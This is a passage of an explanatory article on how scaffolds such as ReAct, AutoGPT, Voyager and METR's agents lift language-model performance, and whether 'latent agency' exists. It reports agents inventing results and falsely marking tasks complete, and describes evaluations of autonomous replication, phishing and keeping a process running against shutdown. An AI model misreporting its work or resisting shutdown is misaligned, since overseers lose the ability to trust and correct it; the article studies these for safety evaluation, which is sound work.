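# Scaffolding uplift and latent agency in reasoning models

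## What a scaffold is and what latent agency would mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. By itself it can answer a question, but it cannot open a file, run a program or see the results. A scaffold is software around the model that makes these things possible. It calls the model repeatedly, runs the commands in the model's output and puts the results into the next call. The model and scaffold together make an AI agent. The same model can score much higher in one scaffold than in another. That difference is the scaffold's uplift, and it can be interpreted only if the baseline is stated.

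Large uplifts raise the question of whether a model that solves problems well can already act by itself toward a goal over many steps, without any training as an agent, so that the scaffold reveals this capacity rather than supplying it. This supposed capacity is called latent agency. The answer matters to safety testers, who examine a model before release and want to know what other people will later get out of it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, expects that users will inevitably put scaffolds around any released model to make it more powerful.

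### From text to action

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A small program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The model's parameters stay the same throughout, and nothing carries over from one call to the next except what the caller puts into the new input. The output at this stage is only a string of characters, even when it is a command to erase a disk.

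Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, formally distinguish text actions from structured actions. Text actions don't change the outside world. Structured actions, which are enclosed in special markers, either use a tool to fetch information or change something in the environment. A separate program has to detect the markers and carry out the action between them.

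Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's reply is a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model would do. A model answering a questionnaire and an agent differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions with an environment and internal processing. In one of their examples, a model learns that it will be replaced. A questionnaire states this in one sentence and requires a yes or no answer. An agent in an office would have to find the relevant email among lunch plans, chat messages and file listings, and infer what it meant. They are writing about safety testing, and they concede that the size of the gap is an open empirical question. But the point also applies to ability. A good answer to "how would you fix this bug?" doesn't show that the system would find the bug, notice that its first repair had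 failed, and try another.

### Four kinds of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. That text includes records of commands with their output and forum threads in which people debug programs, so the model is trained on many written examples of actions. If latent agency exists, these examples are a plausible source of it.

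Chat training comes next and teaches the model to follow instructions and converse. Developers show it sample answers, then reward the kinds of answers people prefer. Reasoning training, which produced OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, is reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer after a long written chain of thought. Agent training gives the model multi-step tasks in which it uses tools and sees the results.

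In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, conventional reinforcement learning on a language model has a horizon of T = 1. The model gives one response *a* to one prompt, and training maximises the expected reward E[r(a)]. Agent training has T > 1. At each step *t*, the model partially observes the state *s* of its environment and takes an action *a*, and the environment then changes. Training maximises the expected discounted sum E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With this objective, an early action such as reading an error log can earn credit for a success twenty steps later.

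R1-style reasoning training falls on the T = 1 side because the chain of thought, however long, is a single response, and nothing outside the model responds while it is being generated. Reasoning models are interesting subjects here because they have strong problem-solving ability but, at least in the pure case, no practice at acting.

### One run of the agent loop

Suppose a small software project has ten automated tests, and one fails. A person tells the agent to make the failing test pass without changing the test.

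The scaffold puts this instruction into a prompt with a list of the available commands and the format for writing them, then calls the model. The output contains a sentence of reasoning and a command to run the tests. The scaffold finds the command by its markers, runs it on an isolated machine and captures the result. Nine tests pass and one fails because of a division by zero in a function that averages a list. The scaffold adds this result to the text so far and calls the model again. The next output contains a command to display the function, and the one after that contains an edit that makes it return zero when the list is empty. When the tests run again, the same one fails, because it checks for an empty value and the function now returns zero. Another call produces a second edit, and all ten tests pass. The model's next output contains a command meaning "submit", and the scaffold stops.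 If that command had never come, a limit on steps, tokens or time would have ended the run.

The scaffold in this story could be a few dozen lines of code, none of which concern division or empty lists. It kept the record, ran the commands, and called the model again after the failed edit. The work continued partly because the scaffold's loop repeats until "submit" appears, and partly because the model made a second attempt when it could have output "submit". Much of the dispute over latent agency is about how to divide the credit in cases like this.

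### What else a scaffold may contain

Most working scaffolds include more than the basic loop. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list the usual parts in a 2026 analysis of agent benchmarks. Tools include a command line, file editing and search. Context management keeps the record within the amount of text the model can take in, for instance by replacing old steps with a summary, and memory stores material outside the prompt for later use. System prompts and planning prompts contain general instructions for the work, and ready-made skill documents contain instructions for particular kinds of task. A scaffold may also prompt the model to criticise its own draft, or call other models or more copies of the same one to do parts of the job.

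It may also sample several answers and select among them by majority vote or with an evaluator. The evaluator can be a program, proof checker or second model that scores each answer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and the evaluator always recognises a correct solution, then k attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right one time in five reaches about 89% with ten attempts, with no change to its parameters.

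These parts differ in how much understanding of the task their designers have built into them. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) distinguishes environment-independent scaffolding, such as a shell, a file system and generic context management, from environment-specific scaffolding, such as a controller or an observation layout designed for one family of tasks. A shell is equally useful for fixing a test and sorting photographs, whereas a controller for one puzzle game contains its developer's ideas about how to play it.

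### Competence, goal-directedness, persistence and the time horizon

Competence is the ability to solve the separate problems that make up a task. Goal-directedness is the extent to which a system uses its competence towards the goal it was given. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing an agent's actual performance with what it would achieve if it made full use of its measured abilities. Persistence is keeping at a goal over many steps, despite errors, distractions and lost context.

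A system that is competent at each step of a long task can still fail if it doesn't correct its mistakes. If a task has twenty steps, the system gets each one right 95% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it succeeds about 36% of the time. Catching and repairing half of its mistakes raises that to about 60%, even if it is no more skilled at any single step.

The most common yardstick for long tasks is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% probability. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures. One way to write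 the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the horizon. The tasks of Kwa and colleagues range from one second to around 30 hours of human time. Picking out the shell script among four file names takes a person three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. In their view tasks of under a minute "do not require agency", so very short horizons reflect knowledge more than action.

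METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of results, explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean, as people often assume, that the agent can work alone for two hours. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so it isn't even on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

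Multiplying the horizon by the same factor can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a scaffold that "multiplies the horizon by ten" may have improved performance a lot or rather little. METR has treated horizons above 16 hours as unreliable since May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report newer measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Every horizon measures a model together with the scaffold that METR chose for it.

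### The argument for latent agency, and its rivals

The case for latent agency has three premises.

1. The model had no agent training.
2. In a scaffold it completes multi-step tasks that it otherwise could not.
3. The scaffold supplies no problem-solving, goal or persistence of its own.

If all three premises hold, the capacity was already in the model, because it has to come from somewhere and the premises rule out the other sources. Finding a real case in which all three hold at once is hard, because each premise has a rival explanation.

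The possibility of undeclared agent training counts against premise 1. Developers publish little about how they train their models, and the parameters of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, don't reveal what it was trained on. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could train its Claude models inside its own scaffold, Claude Code, and adjust each to the other. Their data can neither confirm nor rule out that this explains Claude Code's strong results. If a model was trained in loops, that training could explain its success in one without any latent capacity.

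Premise 2 is too easy to satisfy. In the failing-test example, a model without tools cannot run the tests or save an edit, so if the score depends on the state of the files, it gets zero however good it is at programming. If it is then given a command line and a loop, anything it scores counts as uplift. Such a gain is large almost by definition, and mostly reflects the addition of the command line. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about their own figures, which use a tool-equipped scaffold as the baseline. They note that many of the scaffolds they studied "would look comparatively amazing" against a baseline without tool calls. Comparisons between scaffolds that all let the model act are more informative, and can still show wide gaps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found differences of up to 28 percentage points within a single model on GAIA, a benchmark of questions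 for AI assistants.

Even with a fair baseline, an uplift may come simply from repaired formatting or extra computation. A model may produce the right command in the wrong markers, so that the scaffold ignores it and the run counts as a failure. A more forgiving scaffold would count the same run as a success. METR adjusts its scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks to remove such "spurious failures" before the scored runs. An uplift from this repair is consistent with latent agency, since the model already had the ability, but its size measures a fault in the first test. Extra computation matters because a loop of fifty calls uses far more of it than one reply does, and the selection formula above shows how much repetition alone can improve results. Some of the specialised scaffolds that Gundlach and colleagues examined raised accuracy only by using significantly more tokens. The remedy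 is to give the baseline the same computation budget, for example by having the model answer repeatedly and the same evaluator choose among the answers.

The rival to premise 3 is that the agency lies in the scaffold. One way to test this is to imagine replacing the scaffold with a clerk who carries out each command exactly, copies back the result and understands nothing. The clerk could run the bare loop from the failing-test example. To replace an elaborate scaffold, the clerk would need a manual on when to plan, when to start over and which of ten drafts to keep, and whoever wrote the manual would have done some of the thinking. Such manuals still help strong models. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, control logic written specially for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, brought further gains even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same paper finds earlier results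 consistent with stronger models increasingly working out such procedures themselves. If so, premise 3 becomes easier to meet with each generation. Premise 1 becomes harder to meet, because the models strong enough to manage in a bare loop mostly date from years when developers were training models to act as agents.

### Three strengths of "latent"

People also mean different things by a "latent" ability, depending on how much it takes to bring the ability out.

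Agency is latent in the strongest sense if a prompt alone can bring it out, with the model's parameters and tools unchanged. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-4.1 reports that three short instructions, on persistence, tool use and planning, raised the model's internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, by close to 20%. The figure covers all three instructions together, so it does not show how much the persistence instruction contributed. The guide also describes GPT-4.1 as trained to follow instructions closely "in the agentic setting", so premise 1 fails.

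A weaker sense of latent agency also allows a scaffold, and the three-premise argument depends on this sense. AISafety.info says that latent capabilities are hard to elicit with prompts alone. It counts only code around the model as scaffolding, which normally excludes anything that alters the model's internals.

The weakest sense allows a little fine-tuning, meaning brief further training on a small set of examples. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5 on just 78 complete records of multi-step work, about 3.3 million tokens. Its average score on AgencyBench, a set of ten long software and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised it only to 47.8%. On other benchmarks, run without the command-line scaffold, the 78 examples made little difference (50.0% against 48.7%). This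 is consistent with the idea that they changed how the model behaved in a loop more than what it could solve.

It is hard to say whether so little training data brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. The records came from GPT-5 working with four doctoral students in the same command-line scaffold that the researchers used for testing. The paper's sample query asks for a program that plays the board game Gomoku, which is also one of the ten AgencyBench tasks, so the training data may have closely resembled the test. Xiao and colleagues also list GLM-4.5 among the models designed for agentic work, so it was not new to such tasks.

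## ReAct, AutoGPT and Voyager: the first loops around chat models

In October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao et al., 2022) put a large language model in a loop much like the one in the failing-test example. It used Google's PaLM-540B, which had no chat training, without changing the model's parameters.

An agent normally chooses what to do from a set A of actions available in its environment, such as searching Wikipedia or opening a drawer. ReAct enlarges the set to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An output from L, called a thought, doesn't change the environment but stays in the record for later calls. The agent might use a thought to split the goal into parts, note that one part is finished, or guess that a lamp is on a desk. The prompt includes a few complete human-written examples of thoughts, actions and results in sequence.

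Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with reasoning alone, where the model took no actions and answered from memory, and with acting alone, where it saw the same examples with the thoughts deleted. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, slightly below reasoning alone (29.4%) but above acting alone (25.7%). On the fact-checking set FEVER, ReAct scored highest, with 60.9% against 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone.

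The gains were much larger where the task consisted mostly of actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and moving household objects, the model solved 71% of the games with the best of six prompts that included written thoughts, and 45% with the best acting-only prompt. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the figures were 40% and 30%, while human experts succeeded about 60% of the time. Both versions had the same tools, so letting the model act can't by itself explain the uplift.

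Premise 3 is shakier, because ReAct's simple loop came with detailed prompts. For each type of ALFWorld task, a person had written out example games of the same type, including thoughts that broke down the goal and tracked progress. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's results to the close similarity between these examples and the test tasks, not to alternating thoughts with actions, and finds that even swapping in synonyms can hurt performance. Yao and colleagues had found evidence against this view. When they limited the thoughts to restating the current goal and subgoal, ALFWorld success fell from 71% to 53%. If the critics are right, PaLM was mostly following a plan that a person had already written, which takes some ability but much less than making the plan.

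ReAct also had a characteristic failure in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected the cause was their decoding method, which always picked the most probable next token. With the smaller PaLM models, of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods they tried on HotpotQA, and it became the best only after fine-tuning on 3,000 examples.

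### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. On 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, published AutoGPT, a free program for running GPT-4 in a loop. The launch tweet, reprinted in DirectIndustry (2023), read "You can now give the AI whatever task you like!" ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* reports that Richards was partly inspired by the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, which described how ARC Evals (now METR) had tested GPT-4 as an agent.

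The user typed in a name and role for the agent, an objective and up to five sub-goals. AutoGPT put these into a prompt with a list of commands. According to E2B's *Experimental attempt to make GPT4 fully autonomous*, the commands included searching Google, browsing websites, writing files and running Python programs. GPT-4 had to reply in a fixed format, with separate fields for its thoughts, its plan and one command with arguments. The program extracted the command and asked the user for permission to run it, unless it was in "continuous mode". It then ran the command, recorded the result and called GPT-4 again. Recent steps stayed in the prompt as short-term memory, and a separate store held older material for later retrieval.

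BabyAGI, which the investor Yohei Nakajima published at about the same time, was simpler, with 140 lines of Python according to Taskade. Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, describe a cycle of executing, creating and prioritising tasks. The program took the first task from a list and sent it to GPT-4 along with the objective and the results of related earlier tasks. It saved the reply in a vector database, which stores texts as lists of numbers so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. It then made further calls to the model to write new tasks based on the result and reprioritise the list, and began the cycle again.

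The first version of BabyAGI only wrote about the tasks it was meant to execute. Fortune (2023) reported that the program did not act on GPT-4's responses, and LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* says it can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Given the task of emailing ten customers, it would have produced a text about emailing customers and stored that as the result. By design, it therefore reported tasks as complete when it had not done them. It also could not stop once its task was done, an ability that, according to Taskade, came only with a successor in late April. BabyAGI's persistence should not be credited to GPT-4, because the program would have kept going whatever the model wrote.

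People did get some use out of these programs. AutoGPT users produced a recipe book, a comparison of headphones and an outline for a podcast. But AutoGPT often got stuck repeating the same subtask. Developers blamed its poor memory of what it had already done. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the limited amount of text that GPT-4 could take in at once, which meant that AutoGPT could lose track of its plan during a long run. And because the program fed GPT-4's statements back to it as a record of events, one invented fact could make every later step wrong. When a reporter for *Wired* asked AutoGPT to find a public figure's email address, it couldn't find the right one. Failed runs were also expensive. At the prices of the time, fifty calls with 8,000 tokens of input per call cost a total of $12, not counting GPT-4's output.

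Measurements came more slowly than demonstrations. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) tested AutoGPT-style agents on WebShop and ALFWorld and found that they did significantly better with suggestions from a second model trained on the task. *AutoGen* (2023), by the developers of a rival scaffold, reported trouble getting AutoGPT to follow the rules of a set of small web-browsing tasks. METR later scored AutoGPT in a controlled experiment on GPT-4.

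Some people had expected progress in scaffolding to be fast, almost trivial, and perhaps enough to turn existing models into artificial general intelligence, according to AISafety.info, but it wasn't. General-purpose agents of this kind returned years later in OpenClaw and other third-party projects, built around much stronger models.

### Voyager

In May 2023, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager, a far more elaborate scaffold that used an unmodified GPT-4 to play Minecraft, a game in which players explore, gather materials and craft them into better and better tools. GPT-4 received a text description of the situation in the game and replied with short JavaScript programs that controlled a character.

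Voyager used GPT-4 in three roles. As the curriculum, GPT-4 received the character's possessions, surroundings and record of finished and failed tasks, and proposed the next task, such as obtaining a wood log. As the programmer, it wrote code for that task, which the scaffold ran, returning any error messages. In one case GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", which does not exist in the game, and after receiving the error it rewrote the code to make a wooden axe. As the critic, it judged from the character's state whether the task was complete and, if not, suggested what to change. The scaffold moved on to another task after four failed attempts. When a task succeeded, the scaffold saved the program in a skill library under a description of what the program did. For each later task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs.

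Voyager collected 63 different items within 160 rounds of prompting. A version of AutoGPT that Wang and colleagues rebuilt for Minecraft collected 11, 22 and 25 in its three runs, and a ReAct agent collected between two and four. All three agents used GPT-4. Voyager needed 6 rounds on average to make its first wooden tool, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, and was the only agent to make a diamond tool, which it did in one of three runs.

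The ranking is more trustworthy than the ratios. The paper's headline figure, 15.3 times faster, is the ratio of 92 to 6, and AutoGPT's 92 is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 72. The paper also reports that AutoGPT made a wooden tool in all three runs, but the published item list for one run contains no tools. The budgets weren't quite equal either, since Voyager made extra model calls to choose and check tasks.

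Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the scaffold one at a time:

- With tasks drawn at random in place of GPT-4's proposals, the number of items fell by 93%, since many tasks are impossible without the tools from earlier ones.
- Without the critic, it fell by 73%.
- Without the skill library, Voyager reached iron tools nearly as fast (29 rounds against 21) but levelled off later and never made a diamond tool.
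- With GPT-3.5 writing the code in the same scaffold, Voyager found less than a fifth as many items.

A ten-step task list written by hand also did worse than GPT-4's proposals, but its steps were for obtaining a single diamond, so it was a weak baseline for a test of how many different items the agent could collect.

Another experiment separates the effects of the parts more clearly. Wang and colleagues put each agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. One agent was Reflexion, which extends ReAct by having the model reflect on its mistakes.

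| Agent | Splits task into subgoals | Critic checks the result | Has Voyager's skill library | Successes out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| AutoGPT | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| AutoGPT with library | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Voyager without library | Yes | Yes | No | 11 |
| Voyager | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12 |

Scaffolds with only subgoals or only a critic solved none of the tasks, while a scaffold with both solved almost all of them, even without saved programs. The rebuilt version of AutoGPT counted a subgoal as complete whenever the code ran without an error, even if the character had obtained nothing, which probably explains its score of zero. GPT-4 could catch many of these false completions when a scaffold asked it to check.

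Voyager therefore strongly supports premise 2. The same model obtained a handful of items in a ReAct loop and 63 in a different scaffold, and it was free to act in both. The GPT-3.5 result shows that the scaffold could not make up for a model that was worse at programming.

Premise 3 fails, though, for reasons found in the paper's appendices. The clerk from the earlier thought experiment would need a long manual to run Voyager. The main loop has no exit, so Voyager could not give up. The four-attempt limit kept it from getting stuck on one task, and a stored list of failures let it return to failed tasks later. When the character died, the program revived it nearby with all its possessions. The researchers wrote functions for mining, crafting, smelting and fighting that GPT-4's code could call. They also wrote the overall goal and rules that the next task should be new, should not be too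 hard and should not involve building a shelter, even at night.

At each step, GPT-4 judged which task made sense next, how to do it and, most of the time, whether it had worked. That is much more than answering questions about Minecraft. But Wang and colleagues overstate the model's role when they call the exploration "self-driven", because it was kept going by a loop and a prompt that the researchers had written.

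### What the ARC Evals tests could and couldn't show

While hobbyists were sharing demonstrations, ARC Evals was testing whether such agents were dangerous. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) examines "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to acquire resources, make copies of oneself and cope with unfamiliar obstacles. In what ARC Evals called a pilot study, the team built four agents from language models and simple scaffolds and gave them twelve tasks. One task was to find the names and email addresses of two recent hires at a certain company. Another was to carry out a targeted phishing attack, with an experimenter playing the victim.

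The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They got stuck in loops, invented results and made unrealistic plans, all failures familiar to AutoGPT's users. According to ARC Evals, experimenters approved every action in the web browser but did not correct mistakes. Earlier versions of the tests had allowed small repairs, and without them an agent could nearly finish a task and then fail because of a minor problem. One member of the team thought that being able to solve the parts of a task was quite different from completing it alone from start to finish.

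One reader objected that the report tested whether these particular agents reliably did the tasks, when what matters for safety is whether any agent could. The reader had tried a commercially available browser agent on a slightly easier version of the employee task, and it found two suitable email addresses in about twenty minutes. The team member largely agreed, noting that each agent had made only one scored attempt, that better agents were almost certainly possible, and that some of the tested agents had solved a task marked as failed, counting the dogs in a picture, on other occasions. The report says that its results put no upper limit on what the models could do, and that fine-tuning would probably produce much more competent agents.

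*Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* offers some evidence that the scores weren't a quirk of one team's code. Its author built a separate agent, spent two or three hours improving the prompt while working through the tasks, and got similar results, but skipped the three tasks that seemed hopeless. Even when two modest scaffolds produce similar scores, those scores are weak evidence of how the model would perform with the best scaffold. If someone had tested GPT-4 in Minecraft with only the ReAct loop, they would have concluded that it could pick up dirt and do little else.

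## METR's GPT-4 experiment: training against scaffolding

The ARC Evals pilot did not establish how much better its agents could have become with more work. In March 2024 the same organisation, by then called METR, published an experiment on this question. METR wanted to know how large a safety margin developers should add to their test results, since they might improve a model further after testing it, and anyone who stole its parameters could do the same. The experiment ran several versions of GPT-4 built on the same pretrained model, so it can separate the effect of OpenAI's later training from the effect of the scaffold. Most comparisons of agents mix the two.

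### Tasks, models and scaffolds

METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Some plainly required action, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service from a specification, or keeping a process running while another program tried to shut it down. But question answering and reasoning tasks made up about 60% of the final score by weight. These tasks included questions from GAIA and from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, for which the agent could browse the web. METR had not used any of the 195 tasks while developing its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens on a task.

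The models were the raw pretrained GPT-4, the version that OpenAI released in March 2023 and the update of June 2023. METR left out GPT-4 Turbo because it probably had a different base model. The four scaffolds roughly retraced METR's own work over the previous year:

- "Basic" had a short prompt, a command line and Python, and read the model's actions from plain text.
- "Chat" used OpenAI's chat format and its special syntax for calling tools.
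- "All tools" added web browsing, file editing, image input and tools for structured reasoning, along with better prompts.
- "All tools + RM" had the model propose eight actions at every step and carried out the one that a reward model rated highest. The reward model was a copy of the acting model that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

### A large gain from training and a small one from scaffolds

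| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | Basic, with an example of agent behaviour in the prompt | 5% (±2) |
| June 2023 | Basic | 30% (±6) |
| June 2023 | All tools + RM | 38% (±6) |

METR puts the gain from OpenAI's training at 26 percentage points, about as much as it got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR's own improvements added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 8 ± 8.5 points, so the true gain could have been zero or as much as 16 points, which is still well below 26.

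AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model. METR had already improved the ReAct agent's handling of long outputs and stalled commands, without which it performed very poorly. The choice of scaffold therefore mattered, but it was easier to lose performance with a clumsy scaffold than to gain much with an elaborate one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a similar result with far stronger models, finding that Claude Code and Codex did not outperform METR's default scaffolds.

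Voyager had improved GPT-4's performance much more, but it was built for one game, while METR's scaffolds had to work on tasks ranging from server repair to science questions.

The comparison is also incomplete because METR never ran the pretrained model in the elaborate scaffold. A reward model that rejects bad actions might provide some of the same improvement as training. If so, the scaffold would have accounted for more of the total improvement if METR had added it first.

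### What this does to premise 1

Running the pretrained GPT-4 in the basic scaffold comes close to a pure test of latent agency, because the model had no chat training and the scaffold supplied little beyond a command line. The model failed 95% of the time in this setup.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the pretrained and chat-trained models on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, where they averaged 73.7% and 74.0% respectively. That comparison came before the June update, so the models weren't exactly the ones METR tested, but it suggests that OpenAI's later training hardly changed competence on exam questions, while success on METR's tasks rose sixfold. The difference must therefore lie largely in how the model used what it knew, rather than in how much it knew. A pretrained model may, for example, invent the output of its own command instead of waiting for the real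 output. METR's totals don't show how much of the gain came from fixing faults like that and how much from better planning or recovery from errors.

One can read this as support for latent agency in the weakest sense, where a little further training counts as bringing an ability out. It counts against the three-premise argument, because the version of GPT-4 that worked reasonably well as an agent had received training that the other version had not.

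Some of that training concerned tools. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes the June version as fine-tuned to detect when a request needs a function call and reply with the function's name and arguments in a fixed format. For example, if a user asks it to email Anya about coffee on Friday, the model should output a call to an email function with an address and a message. This covers one step of the agent loop. The announcement doesn't mention practice on long tasks, so the training it describes falls between plain chat training and agent training as defined earlier. METR goes further and describes the model as already "competently fine-tuned for agency".

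The basic scaffold did not use the function-calling format, so if function-calling training helped GPT-4 reach 30%, it must have taught the model something more general than the format's syntax. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the 26-point gain came from learning to follow instructions and how much from learning to act. Premise 1 is therefore false or at best unproven for the 30% agent. The 5% agent probably satisfies premise 1 but does little to satisfy premise 2.

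METR's caveats weaken this conclusion somewhat. The team spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model and thought better results were likely. It had also tested some task families on an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, and kept those families only if the agent had some success. This favours tasks within reach of trained models and may exaggerate the differences between agents.

Other caveats suggest that scaffolds and further tuning could have added more than 8 points. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, and it did not try obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. Its tasks were also not especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have put less work into dangerous capabilities, which would leave outsiders more room to improve them. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain".

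### Compute-equivalent gain

Three months before METR's report, a survey reported much larger numbers. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) collected published results on "post-training enhancements", which include tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods of choosing among answers, and fine-tuning. Ten points on a mathematics test isn't the same amount of progress as ten points on a knowledge test, so they converted every improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

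Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation C, and it scores *p* on some benchmark. With the enhancement, the same model scores *p\**. If an unenhanced model would need training computation C′ to reach *p\**, then

CEG = C′ / C

A CEG of 5 means that the enhancement was worth as much, on that benchmark, as five times the training computation.

Their main example of a scaffold is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), which explores many possible sequences of actions and uses test results, the model's own ratings and its reflections on failures to decide which to pursue. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. OpenAI has not published the training computation of either model, but common estimates are 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these estimates, LATS more than made up for a tenfold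 difference in training computation, so its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is above 10.

Even in this simple case, the result depends on which baseline is used. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, by Lifland, Becker and Campos, lists scores of 48.1% for GPT-3.5 alone and 86.9% for GPT-3.5 in LATS. It also lists four published scores for GPT-4 alone, between 67% and 87%. GPT-3.5 in LATS clearly beats their average of 79% but only ties with the highest.

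The most striking figure, a CEG of about 400 on the HotpotQA questions, rests on much weaker evidence. LATS scored 71 and ReAct 32, a difference of 39 points. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points. If every tenfold increase in training computation adds 15 points, then a gain of 39 points requires 10^(39/15), or about 400, times as much computation. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain because they fitted the trend to only two models. If GPT-4's lead had been 20 points, the same calculation would have given about 90.

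### How both results can be right

METR's result looks less unusual when converted to the same units. Moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, which used roughly ten times the training computation, raised scores on METR's tasks by about 26 points. Under the logarithmic rule used for HotpotQA, an 8-point gain therefore corresponds to a CEG of 10^(8/26), or about 2. The conversion is crude and has wide error bars, but 2 is still far below 10, let alone 400.

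Much of the remaining difference comes from the baseline. On HumanEval, Davidson and colleagues compared an agent that could test and revise its code with a model that answered directly. METR's baseline already had a command line and a loop, so both of the scores it compared included the largest benefit of a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues saw the problem with using a bare model as the baseline, and gave no CEG for many scaffolds because a bare model can't browse the web or play Minecraft however much computation goes into training it. They recommended comparing different agent designs on the same agent benchmark, which is more or less what METR then did.

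Lifland and colleagues estimated that LATS also uses about 80 times as much computation per attempt on HumanEval, and its developers later confirmed to them a figure of about 168 times. Repeated attempts alone can produce a large gain on HumanEval. An OpenAI programming model, code-davinci-002, solved 47.0% of the problems with one attempt each, and 92.1% with 100 attempts each and a perfect evaluator to choose among them.

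METR's tasks offered less scope for this. METR considered LATS and the related Reflexion as baselines, but both assume that an agent can submit several answers and learn how each one did, which the tasks did not allow. METR's agents had also stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. Newer agents kept improving well beyond that point. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that raising their budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved their performance on software tasks by about 25%.

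CEG estimates also depend on the choice of benchmark. Researchers who invent a method tend to publish the tests where it does well, and a high CEG may only mean that extra training computation does little for that particular test. For example, Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting had a CEG above 9 on many benchmarks in the paper that introduced it. When they recalculated the CEG using other models and mostly less mathematical tests, nearly all the values fell between 1.2 and 2.

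Scaffolds can still produce large gains. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold that provided a command line, Python and a file editor. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. That is a gain of about 29 points over a baseline that could already act, more than three times what METR had found. But the best scaffolds on such leaderboards typically use more computation and include bug-fixing instructions tailored to the benchmark, such as separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing a test and trying again.

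### Forecasting later gains

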